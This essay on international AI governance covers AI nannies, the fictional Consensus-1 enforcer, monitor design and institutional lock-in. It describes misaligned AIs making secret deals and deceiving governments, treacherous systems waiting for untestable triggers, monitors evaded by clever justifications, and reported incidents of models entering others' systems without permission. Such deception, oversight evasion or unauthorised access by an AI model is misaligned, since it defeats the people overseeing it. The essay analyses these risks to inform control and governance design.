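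The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed giving an AI much greater authority. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* describes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and help to end disease and scarcity. It would have strong built-in inhibitions against changing its goals and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

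Goertzel argued for an AI nanny because he believed technology would let small groups do more and more damage and human authorities wouldn't be able to keep up. He thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a far more intelligent AI that could safely transform the world, and would give people time to work out how to do that. He conceded that setting it up would require either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party imposing it on everyone else. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny designed to permanently prevent the singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence.

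In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a system with a narrower job, which he called a Gatekeeper. It would be a superintelligence whose goal was to prevent anyone from creating another one, while interfering as little as possible in everything else. This is close to what a permanent ban on superintelligence needs, but the ban's founders would have to build a superintelligence to enforce it.

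In *AI 2027*, rival powers jointly create an enforcer called Consensus-1. The leading AI systems design it, and governments agree to install it. This happens in both of the scenario's endings and again in a 2026 sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

| Story | Who designs Consensus-1 | Whom it serves | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Race" ending of *AI 2027* | A misaligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese AI | The two AIs, though the public believes it serves everyone | It kills humanity in 2030 |
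| "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* | An American AI aligned with its controllers and a misaligned Chinese AI | Mainly the United States, and the Chinese AI, which gets a share of space | Most people prosper, but China's government falls and the United States controls a world government |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | One aligned AI and two misaligned ones | The parties to a secret division of space | Humanity survives but gets only a quarter of space |

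In the slowdown ending, the American AI tells the White House about the secret deal, but the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Chinese leaders therefore help install an enforcer without knowing what it is for.

The stories are not recommendations. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has since backed a less centralised plan, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise. Under it, each country would regulate its own companies and be able to verify what the others were doing.

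The way Consensus-1 takes over could make an agreement harder to break over time. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. A country that changed its mind partway through would face its own new chips as well as its rival's chips. Suppose both countries have the same number of chips, strength is proportional to chips, and each country has replaced a fraction p. The defector would have 1 − p on its side and 1 + p against it. With 30% replaced, it would be outnumbered 130 to 70.

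This protection is much weaker if one country starts far ahead. In the slowdown ending, the United States has five times as much computing power as China. Once both countries had replaced a fraction p of their chips, the United States would have 5(1 − p) on its side and 1 + 5p against it, so it would have more computing power than its opponents until p reached 40%. China would be wise to insist that the United States replace its chips first.

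Once most chips had changed, the enforcer could find the remaining hidden ones, so people wouldn't need to find them all themselves. But the same mechanism would protect a badly designed enforcer from everyone who wanted to remove it. According to a note in *AI 2027*, this kind of treaty is impossible today and would become easy to design only after someone had solved alignment for superintelligence.

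### The circularity objection

If nobody can reliably align advanced AI, a regime that depends on aligned AI seems to assume a solution to the problem that made the regime necessary. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made an early version of this objection to Goertzel's proposal. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence.

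Goertzel had answered a more extreme objection in 2011, that a nanny would be even harder to build than a superintelligence that kept its good goals while it redesigned itself. He replied that keeping goals intact through such changes was very hard, whereas his nanny would stay roughly as it was. That removes one difficulty, but its designers would still have to give it the right goals at the start, and Goertzel conceded that there was no perfect way to do so. He wanted the nanny instructed to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but it might misunderstand that instruction too. Its control of the world's surveillance and robots could then make it impossible to correct.

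The best reply to the objection is that a monitor can be much narrower and weaker than the systems it guards against. The jointly built inspector could be a small model that people had already studied for years. It would need no internet access, no memory of earlier inspections, and no abilities beyond choosing between two answers. If it were misaligned, it could miss violations or waste people's time, but it couldn't seize power. People could keep testing it by planting violations. This approach requires only a model that does one limited job well enough, not a general solution to alignment.

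This reply works best for a worldwide halt, in which nobody is allowed to build anything more capable than existing models. It becomes weaker as the monitor has more to do.

Weak monitors would struggle to oversee a consortium building increasingly capable AI. Goertzel compared his AI nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, but a weak monitor watching a superintelligence would be in the chimpanzees' position. In *AI 2027*, an older model examines every line of code written by its much more capable successor and finds some troubling signs, but the company keeps using the successor. A consortium could train stronger monitors, but it would then have to verify that they were trustworthy.

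A monitor enforcing a ban on AI research might also have to recognise a dangerous training method that nobody had seen before. A model that understood the field well enough to do so might be able to carry out the banned research itself. Inspectors could instead use a simpler monitor that flagged everything unfamiliar, but this would delay a lot of harmless work.

The reply doesn't apply to treaty-following agents that run large parts of a government, or to an AI nanny, because these must be capable and have real power to be useful. The circularity objection to them stands until someone solves alignment, and by then the world might need them less.

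A weak monitor would also become less effective over time if it stayed the same while violators got better AI, which would help them disguise their work. An agreement that relied on weak monitors would therefore have to keep stronger models away from potential violators, which is difficult because people have already downloaded many capable ones.

### How teams of monitors behave

An inspectorate would probably use teams of AI agents, with one reading code, another checking logs and a third summarising the results. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found, across 12 tasks in two practical settings, that agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a team.

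Discussion between agents can also make their judgment worse. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which models often switched from right answers to wrong ones after seeing other models' reasoning, even when the more competent models were in the majority. An inspectorate could guard against this by having each agent record its answer before seeing the others'.

Treaty-following agents have a further weakness when they work in teams. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might judge its own step lawful even when the team as a whole was breaking the treaty. In the example of the split training run, four agents could each approve a run below the limit, and none would be responsible for adding the runs together. An inspectorate could assign one agent to add them up and make a named person answerable for the result, but that agent would need to see all four runs.

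Agents may also become harder to oversee as they grow more capable. Maas and Olasunkanmi write that an agent with enough legal skill might justify a violation so cleverly that nobody could find the flaw in its argument. For a worldwide halt, this is a reason to build inspectors from older, simpler models. A consortium that kept advancing could not rely on older models for long, because its monitors would need to keep up with its newest systems.

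## Could such an arrangement last indefinitely?

Every arrangement described so far has a weakness that would probably end it eventually. Chip limits leave a chance each year that someone will discover a training method that needs much less computing power, and simple AI inspectors fall behind as violators get better AI. The most detailed argument that an institution could last longer is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

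Finnveden and colleagues describe what people could do with AGI, but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They think it could turn out well or very badly, and the same methods would work for a wise goal or a terrible one. Their examples of goals that an institution might preserve include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which resembles a permanent ban on superintelligence, and reverence for a particular religion.

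To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual risk of failure averaging about one in ten million. The 2% annual risk used in the earlier examples is nearly 200,000 times higher.

The argument has three premises: that an institution can store its goals without loss, that AI systems can carry them out faithfully, and that a dominant institution can stop anyone from disrupting it. The table gives the authors' confidence in each premise and in the conclusion over different periods.

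| Claim, assuming AGI is available | Confidence of Finnveden and colleagues |
|---|---|
| An institution can store complex goals without loss | "Solid" |
| AI systems can carry out the goals faithfully, without drifting | Somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't rule out every source of drift |
| A dominant institution can prevent disruption | "Solid" |
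| A civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years | Especially confident, because it could stop changing altogether |
| A civilisation could be stable for trillions of years | More likely than not, leaving aside alien civilisations, and worth at least a 20% probability |

### Storing a goal without losing any of it

A written constitution can't record its founders' answers to questions they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by modern technology. With AGI, founders could spend months explaining their goal to an AI system and working through borderline cases, such as whether four linked training runs count as one. Centuries later, officials could put a new case to an unaltered copy of the system. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares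 this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

The copy has to remain unaltered, but computer memory occasionally fails. The simplest protection is to store each bit three times and use the majority value. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100 million. Error-correcting codes achieve the same thing with much less storage. A theorem in information theory shows that, for long messages and under certain assumptions, a fixed multiple of the original storage is enough to make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

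Engineers can protect a calculation in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as many machines as a million-step one.

Storing the data in many places protects it against larger accidents. Suppose an institution keeps copies at ten sites, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any given year, and replaces any lost copies by the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰. This calculation excludes events that could hit every site at once, such as a world war or a deliberate attack, which is why the argument also needs dominance. The premise is as strong as Finnveden and colleagues say for the narrow task of preserving information.

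### Keeping the AI systems faithful

An AI system can change as it learns, even if it is stored without errors. An AI inspector has to learn about new chips and training methods, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as they seem to be in people, new experience might change them. Error correction can't prevent this, because the change comes from learning and not from a computer error.

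Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem. It would need systems only about as capable as people. It could ban competing systems designed with less care, so its engineers could use slow and expensive methods to understand their own. The systems' goals would not have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a system that guarded against weapons of mass destruction could get some borderline cases wrong, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

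The main defence against drift is to reset the systems regularly. Suppose 1% of an institution's AI inspectors drift each year, and its checks catch nine in ten of those that drift but never the others. Without resets, about 10% of the inspectors would have drifted undetected after a century, and half after 700 years. If the institution restored every inspector to its original state each month, fewer than 0.1% would have drifted at any one time.

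A reset also erases everything the inspector has learned, which hardly matters for checking a single data centre but would ruin a ten-year investigation. For long jobs, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having recently reset copies supervise the experienced ones. The supervisors would approve each result without studying all the material behind it, so they would be less exposed to whatever might have changed the experienced copies' goals.

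The institution would also test its AI systems in simulated emergencies, but some situations are easy to recognise and impossible to fake. For example, if nobody can work out the factors of an enormous number, testers can't show them to the system, and a treacherous system could behave perfectly until it saw them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems closely during such unusual events and using tools that read their internal workings. They think these tools are more likely than not to become good enough if an institution is willing to pay for them, but they acknowledge significant uncertainty.

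Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the possibility that an AI system which starts out aligned will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if its developers keep checking it. Developers correct only the drift they can see, so the rest accumulates. In one simulation of 10,000 AI agents, the aligned share declined with the logarithm of the number of rounds of checking, so each tenfold increase in rounds reduced it by about the same amount. Drift slowed because the checks removed the agents that changed fastest. It was more harmful when few of the agents were slow to drift at the start.

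The evidence from real models is mixed. When Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, one hardly drifted, while misalignment in the other rose and then fell. They guess that their hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or harmless. Regular resets would also prevent most of the accumulated drift it depends on. The danger would return whenever the institution upgraded its AI, because engineers would then be changing the original that every copy is reset to.

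### What a vote can fix

For important decisions, the institution could ask several fresh copies of an AI judge and follow the majority. Each copy would read a different summary of the evidence, with the arguments in a different order, so that the decision would be less likely to depend on how the case happened to be presented.

If each of five judges independently makes a mistake with probability p, the chance that at least three do so in the same case is

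P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p at 1%, this is 0.00000985, or about one wrong majority in 100,000 cases. But the judges may also share a flaw. The last column of the table shows the results if something misleads all of them at once in one case in 1,000.

| Number of judges | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority with a shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
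| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The shared flaw makes a panel of five judges about 100 times more likely to rule wrongly, and adding judges hardly helps. An institution that made 1,000 important rulings a year would average one wrong majority ruling a century without the flaw and about one a year with it.

Judges that are copies of one model are likely to share flaws. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only to guard against drift that is effectively random. Judges built by separate teams on separate data would share fewer flaws, but the institution would have to verify every design. A violator who discovered what misled the judges could also use it every time until the institution noticed, rather than wait for the one case in 1,000 to come up by chance.

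Most wrong rulings would do little lasting harm, and officials could reverse many of them, so the vote is a useful safeguard against everyday mistakes. But its success against random errors is no reason to expect the risk to be tiny over a million years, when a single shared flaw could matter more than all the random errors together.

### Why past regimes changed

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years, which seems to be strong evidence against permanence. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about governments that try to control every part of life in his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived and asked whether this was "inherent or accidental". He thought totalitarianism would be one of the most important global risks if later dictators could learn from their predecessors'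 mistakes.

Hitler's Reich, which he claimed would last a thousand years, lasted less than thirteen, until Germany lost a war. Killing within the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives and moved the country towards a market economy. Caplan concluded that to last, a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in the system. Shielding them from the outside world would help, but a country that cuts itself off falls dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, and Caplan considered any movement towards one the great political danger.

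Finnveden and colleagues use Caplan's work for a different purpose, to show that the old causes of change might not apply to an institution run by AGI:

- **Invasion.** An institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies.
- **The example of richer neighbours.** Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no such countries to compare with.
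- **Succession.** AI systems don't age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins.
- **New technology.** Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. A dominant institution could adopt any useful invention itself, so a new technology would be unlikely to let a weak group overtake it.
- **Revolt.** Many coups succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside. Aligned AI systems would do neither, and a population facing an overwhelmingly stronger force could not win without them.

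The importance of succession is disputed. Caplan considered it by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist states, but Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than ageing. If so, an institution that had solved succession but still had rivals would gain much less than one that also had no rivals.

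Caplan's argument is also a reason to worry about such an arrangement succeeding. In Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance, which he called a guess, that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

### Dominance

Three of the five causes disappear only if no outside power strong enough to matter remains. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that it might be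 perpetually stable.

An exclusive consortium such as MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI would not be a singleton, because it would control only one technology and its members would keep their armies, taxes and borders. It might become a singleton if it built superintelligence first and used it to subdue everyone else, but its members would presumably have joined to prevent that.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that a dominant institution could watch anyone who might threaten it, and their figures allow an estimate of the cost. In 2022, renting eight A100 chips, which together may do about as many calculations as a human brain, cost around $10 an hour. Using that much computing power to watch each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, six or seven times the world's annual output. In the past, computing prices fell by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A decade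 of progress at those rates would cut the annual bill to between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion.

The international monopoly could probably last indefinitely if it prevented rivals from building weapons of mass destruction, gaining comparable military strength or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. But stopping a hidden AI project may require much closer surveillance than stopping a rival army, because the project would involve far fewer people and machines.

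Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that rate never changed, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An institution run by AI should do better, because its nuclear power stations would keep working even if dust from an asteroid impact or volcano killed the world's crops. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since an attack that would do limited damage in a divided world might spread everywhere in a centralised one.

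### Decay and stagnation

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that large institutions stay healthy, even when they have no enemies. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he describes how software decays. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, until parts that used to be separate depend on one another and further changes become harder. Reorganising the program helps for a while, but its owners almost always end up replacing it. Hanson sees the same pattern in legal systems and empires, and worries that global governance will follow it.

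Decay does not always make an institution more likely to fail. Hanson notes that a company's chance of failing in a given year doesn't seem to depend on its age, although older companies grow more slowly. He also cites a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Neither pattern matches what a self-entrenching regime needs, which is a risk of collapse that falls with age.

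None of these institutions could restore its officials to their original condition, so they are an imperfect guide to one that could. Hanson addresses part of this reply in another Overcoming Bias post, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He points out that software is already immortal but still changes and decays, and that cities and nations often outlive their original values. He also doubts that designers will be able to keep an AGI's values separate from everything else it learns.

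Resetting an AI system undoes its accumulated changes but doesn't prepare it for changes in the world. An AI inspector trained in 2030 could retain the same definition of forbidden training in 2130 and still fail to recognise the methods in use by then. Updating it would keep it useful but could introduce errors. The institution could avoid this choice only by preventing the changes that would make the inspector outdated.

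Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an institution that feared drift enough could forbid its AI systems to study unsettling arguments, halt progress in philosophy, and finally halt all technological and social change. They are especially confident about the first few million years because this option exists. But people would give up every future cure and invention, including ones that might protect them. If the institution froze technology too early, it would also be unable to leave Earth before the ageing sun killed all complex life, one to two billion years from now. An arrangement meant to last a century could allow much more change, but the confidence that comes from stopping change would not apply to it.

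Hanson does not think decay guarantees an escape from a bad world government. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that without outside threats such a government could more easily preserve itself, even if it was harmful, though it might also promise more than it delivered. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he argues that present forms of government probably wouldn't last long on a world scale, but a more competent form might be very good at preventing rivals. His example is futarchy, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them.

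An AI monopoly could also decay without ending. The organisation might keep its headquarters, budget and legal rights for centuries while its inspectors gradually stopped catching violators. The risk that matters for safety is that the ban fails, and that risk could rise for years before anyone noticed.

### Reaching stability from an unstable start

Finnveden and colleagues explicitly assume that someone has already built AGI, aligned it and won uncontested power. They add that if nobody solves alignment in time, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Their argument is awkward to use in defence of a worldwide halt, because a halt would prohibit the AI systems that are supposed to make the institution last. An exclusive consortium could eventually build those systems, but it would first have to survive its early years without them.

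An institution could last indefinitely even if it weren't fully stable at first. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a government could reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that was very likely to survive for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. It could start with modest rules and add stricter ones as its power grew.

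Longer periods of safety are not enough to make a government last indefinitely. Suppose the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, but every period has a 10% chance of ending in failure. The government would have a 48% chance of completing the first seven periods, which add up to 1,270 years, and a 17% chance of completing seventeen, or about 1.3 million years. Over unlimited time it would certainly fail, as it would with the slowly falling hazard in the earlier table. If the chance of failure also halved each time, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the government would have an 81% chance of never failing. MacAskill's idea therefore works only if each period makes the next one less likely to end in failure, as well as longer.

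An AI governance regime might last for a while as it found hidden chips, improved its inspectors and got governments used to cooperating. But nothing guarantees that these improvements would keep pace with cheaper training methods.

### A treaty body without dominance

MacAskill argues that countries could make AI-enforced agreements last indefinitely even if no country dominated the others. Two countries could align an AGI with a treaty, much as a single government could align one with a constitution. They would also need a verifiable agreement that every military and law-enforcement AI system and robot in both countries would obey the treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers could read an AGI's goals clearly from its weights. Such treaties could appeal to both sides because they would avoid the losses of conflict.

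This is the most promising way to apply the argument to an AI monopoly, but it would require a great deal from the members. The ordinary treaty body described earlier would have inspectors, records and perhaps control over chip licences, while its members kept their own forces. Even if those members preserved the treaty's meaning perfectly and built inspectors that never drifted, they could still change their minds. If a treaty depended on two powerful countries, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of abandoning it, the treaty would have a 37% chance of lasting fifty years, however good its error correction was.

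The arrangement would also still face causes of change that are absent from the dominant institution Finnveden and colleagues describe. Member countries would get new leaders, and voters could elect governments that wanted to leave. If a country outside the treaty became much richer by using more advanced AI, members would see its example, just as Soviet officials saw the West's. Intelsat ended because new technology changed what its most powerful member wanted, without a revolt or an invasion.

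A stable balance of power would be a poor substitute for dominance because it would also protect violators. MacAskill suggests that future technology could make defence so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another, leaving each one's institutions in place indefinitely. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on cyberattacks and bombing as a last resort. If those no longer worked, a determined country could train whatever AI systems it liked behind its defences.

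Bostrom suggests that a singleton could also arise from a shared moral code, without a central ruler. People who followed the code would treat one another better than they treated outsiders, so once enough had joined, it would be in everyone else's interest to join too. An AI treaty whose members sold chips only to one another would work similarly, and might become harder to leave as membership grew. The incentive would be weakest for a country that expected superintelligence to give it everything the others were withholding.

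A treaty body could slow some kinds of decay by using the methods for storing goals and resetting inspectors. But it would not be as stable as a dominant institution unless its members gave up the practical ability to leave, by placing their armed forces under systems that would enforce the treaty against them. States that agreed to this would have created a dominant institution.

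## Would states agree to it, and would that make it legitimate?

No country has agreed to hand its frontier AI development to an international body. Governments might reconsider if they believed that AGI was close and that a rival could build it first. Whether they agreed would also depend on the design, because the countries that would give up the most under Intelsat for AGI are different from those that would give up the most under the worldwide halt drafted by Scher and colleagues.

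The halt's Executive Council would begin with just the United States and China so that they could change the rules quickly. It might later admit other countries with great power or special influence over AI.

| | Intelsat for AGI | US–China halt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps control of most decisions and about half the equity | Gives up its lead and shares control equally with China |
| China | Can join as an ordinary member. If it keeps training frontier models outside the project, it loses AI-related trade | Gets an equal say, but has to admit inspectors |
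| Chip-making countries | Get more orders and, except for Taiwan, founding seats, but lose some customers | Have to let inspectors monitor their factories and stop work on better AI chips |
| Other countries | Get a small share of the equity and cheap access to AI if they stop frontier training | Keep using existing AI, but give up more capable systems |

### What could persuade the United States

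In the plan he wrote for Forethought, MacAskill lists what other countries could offer the United States. They could share the cost, give the project priority for advanced chips, and provide researchers who might refuse to help if the United States alone would end up in control. An international project might also attract American scientists who would hesitate to work for their own government.

A government that could afford to build AGI alone, and expected to profit from it, would need some reason besides cost-sharing to share it. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing received their 10% of the equity for free, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost for 52% of the equity. Compared with paying for the same run alone, it would save about $420 billion and give up 48% of the revenue. It would come out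 ahead only if the run earned less than about $880 billion, and so lost money.

MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make. The countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment could stop supplying the United States, or offer to supply China instead. Allies could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI. They could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. At the extreme, some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

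He accepts that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but argues that governments facing the total loss of their power would behave differently. He also argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan would leave the United States in control of most decisions. But an embargo would also hurt the countries imposing it, and several of them depend on American military protection.

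Whether the United States would agree depends largely on whether its leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. MacAskill gives the example of algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. If they do expect an explosion, he thinks an international project becomes more likely, because they would be willing to make much larger sacrifices. But the same belief could also make them less willing to join, because a country that expects to gain more from winning is less inclined to share the gains.

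### What the others would want

China would have little reason to join Intelsat for AGI, because it would not be an equal partner. Even if it bought every share on sale, it could not block a major decision by itself. MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he assumed the United States would not accept its membership. The halt would offer China much more, by stopping the American companies that are ahead of it and giving it half the seats on the council.

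For the same reason, it would be harder to persuade Washington to accept the halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. As of mid-2025, they judged that neither government was worried enough to agree. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, because even a 10% chance of human extinction should motivate them. But a leader could accept that figure and still refuse for fear that the other side would cheat. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

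The chip-making countries would do better under Intelsat for AGI. MacAskill thinks a huge increase in the project's own demand for chips could make up for the sales they lost elsewhere. They also have the most bargaining power, but only until the project has the chips it needs. Taiwan would have no founding seat, even though it makes most of the world's advanced processors.

Most other countries could not train a frontier model anyway, so they would give up little at first by promising not to. The financial reward would also be small. Suppose 150 countries with six billion people were in good standing and the project distributed $1 trillion a year in profit. A country of 50 million people would receive about $750 million, or $15 per person, while the American share would be about $1,500 per American. As better methods made frontier training cheaper, more countries would be able to do it,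 and they would be asked to give up much more for the same $15 per person. Cheap access to the project's AI might be worth far more than the dividend, but the project would control that access.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China agreed on a halt, nearly every other country would follow. The two countries would offer the others security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that held out. This is plausible, given how much trade and military power the two have. But even if the other countries joined, that would not settle whether they had consented.

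### Why the founding period is dangerous

A country may lose some influence by joining late, but it might lose its independence by staying out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project could become a world government even if nobody planned it. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. Forethought considers this speculative, but plausible enough to plan for.

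Other governments can make the same calculation before the project succeeds. Forethought warns that countries left outside might steal the model's weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

A simple model shows when an attack would look worthwhile. Suppose a rival thinks there is a chance q that the finished project will dominate it, and counts that as a loss of L. An attack would cost c and have a chance s of stopping the project. The rival has a reason to attack if

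q > c / (s × L)

If the rival would lose 100 from domination and 30 from a war, and an attack had a 50% chance of working, it would attack when it thought domination was more than 60% likely. If the project offered it benefits worth 10, which it would lose by attacking, it would attack only when it thought domination was more than 80% likely. Stealing the weights would be much less damaging to the rival than a war. If it would lose only 5 from theft, and theft worked equally well, it would steal them when it thought domination was more than 10% likely.

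The model is much simpler than a government's real decision about war, but it helps to explain why timing matters. If the project improved its defences until an attack had only a 30% chance of working, a war with losses of 30 would no longer be worthwhile. A rival that saw those defences coming would have a reason to attack before they were ready.

Forethought proposes giving outsiders large benefits and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty. The benefits are easier to provide than the reassurance, because a promise of restraint is hard to believe when the country making it expects to become too powerful for anyone to punish. MacAskill's plan to pay for much larger training runs could alarm rivals further by leaving them less time to react. Bringing more countries into the coalition would reduce the number of potential attackers, but the remaining ones would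 face a stronger opponent and might feel even less secure.

The halt would ban new training but leave existing models in use, so developers would have a reason to rush to finish their largest runs before it took effect. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence. Governments would find this easier to accept than a sudden ban, but developers would learn from each stage that stricter limits were coming.

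### What governments and companies had accepted by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for overseeing it all. The accord followed several incidents, including four in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

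The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump described it as "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The auditors could become useful to a future inspectorate. But the accord lets competing developers continue their work, whereas an exclusive consortium would replace them with a single developer.

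Finland and Norway came closer to asking for an international authority. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September with the support of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain levels of ability.

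Even if UN members created that institution, it would not be a monopoly, because it would call a meeting when someone crossed a threshold, whereas a consortium would forbid anyone else to cross it. The original signatories included four of the nine countries that MacAskill wants as founders (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands), but neither the United States nor China. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that Trump told the UN the day after the statement appeared that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

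Six governments and ten companies made more detailed promises in Paris on 9 November. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands joined companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI in promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share their testing tools. This would help countries agree on what a model can do, which they would need to do to apply any threshold based on ability. However, national authorities would keep oversight, and the signatories did not agree to stop or limit any training.

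*AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, began a dialogue on AI in September, when China's president, Xi Jinping, spent three days at the White House. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This official warning makes it harder to argue that China would never take the danger seriously. But a state can recognise a danger and still refuse foreign inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic bombs in 1946, even though both understood what the bombs could do.

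Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal does not include a monopoly. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, the compact could reach countries that the September call did not.

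AI companies have also moved closer to accepting limits in principle. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agree that AI development needs to slow down. However, Hiscott and Hendrycks report that a deal for their companies to stress-test each other's public models was nearly agreed earlier in the year but never completed. If two American companies struggle to let each other test products that anyone can already use, two rival governments will find it much harder to open their secret data centres.

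Some measures would not need American or Chinese consent. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants every country to bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. A large enough group of countries could put real pressure on AI companies this way, and the proposal resembles one of the threats on MacAskill's list. It would work less well against a government that was building AI for its own armed forces and did not need foreign customers.

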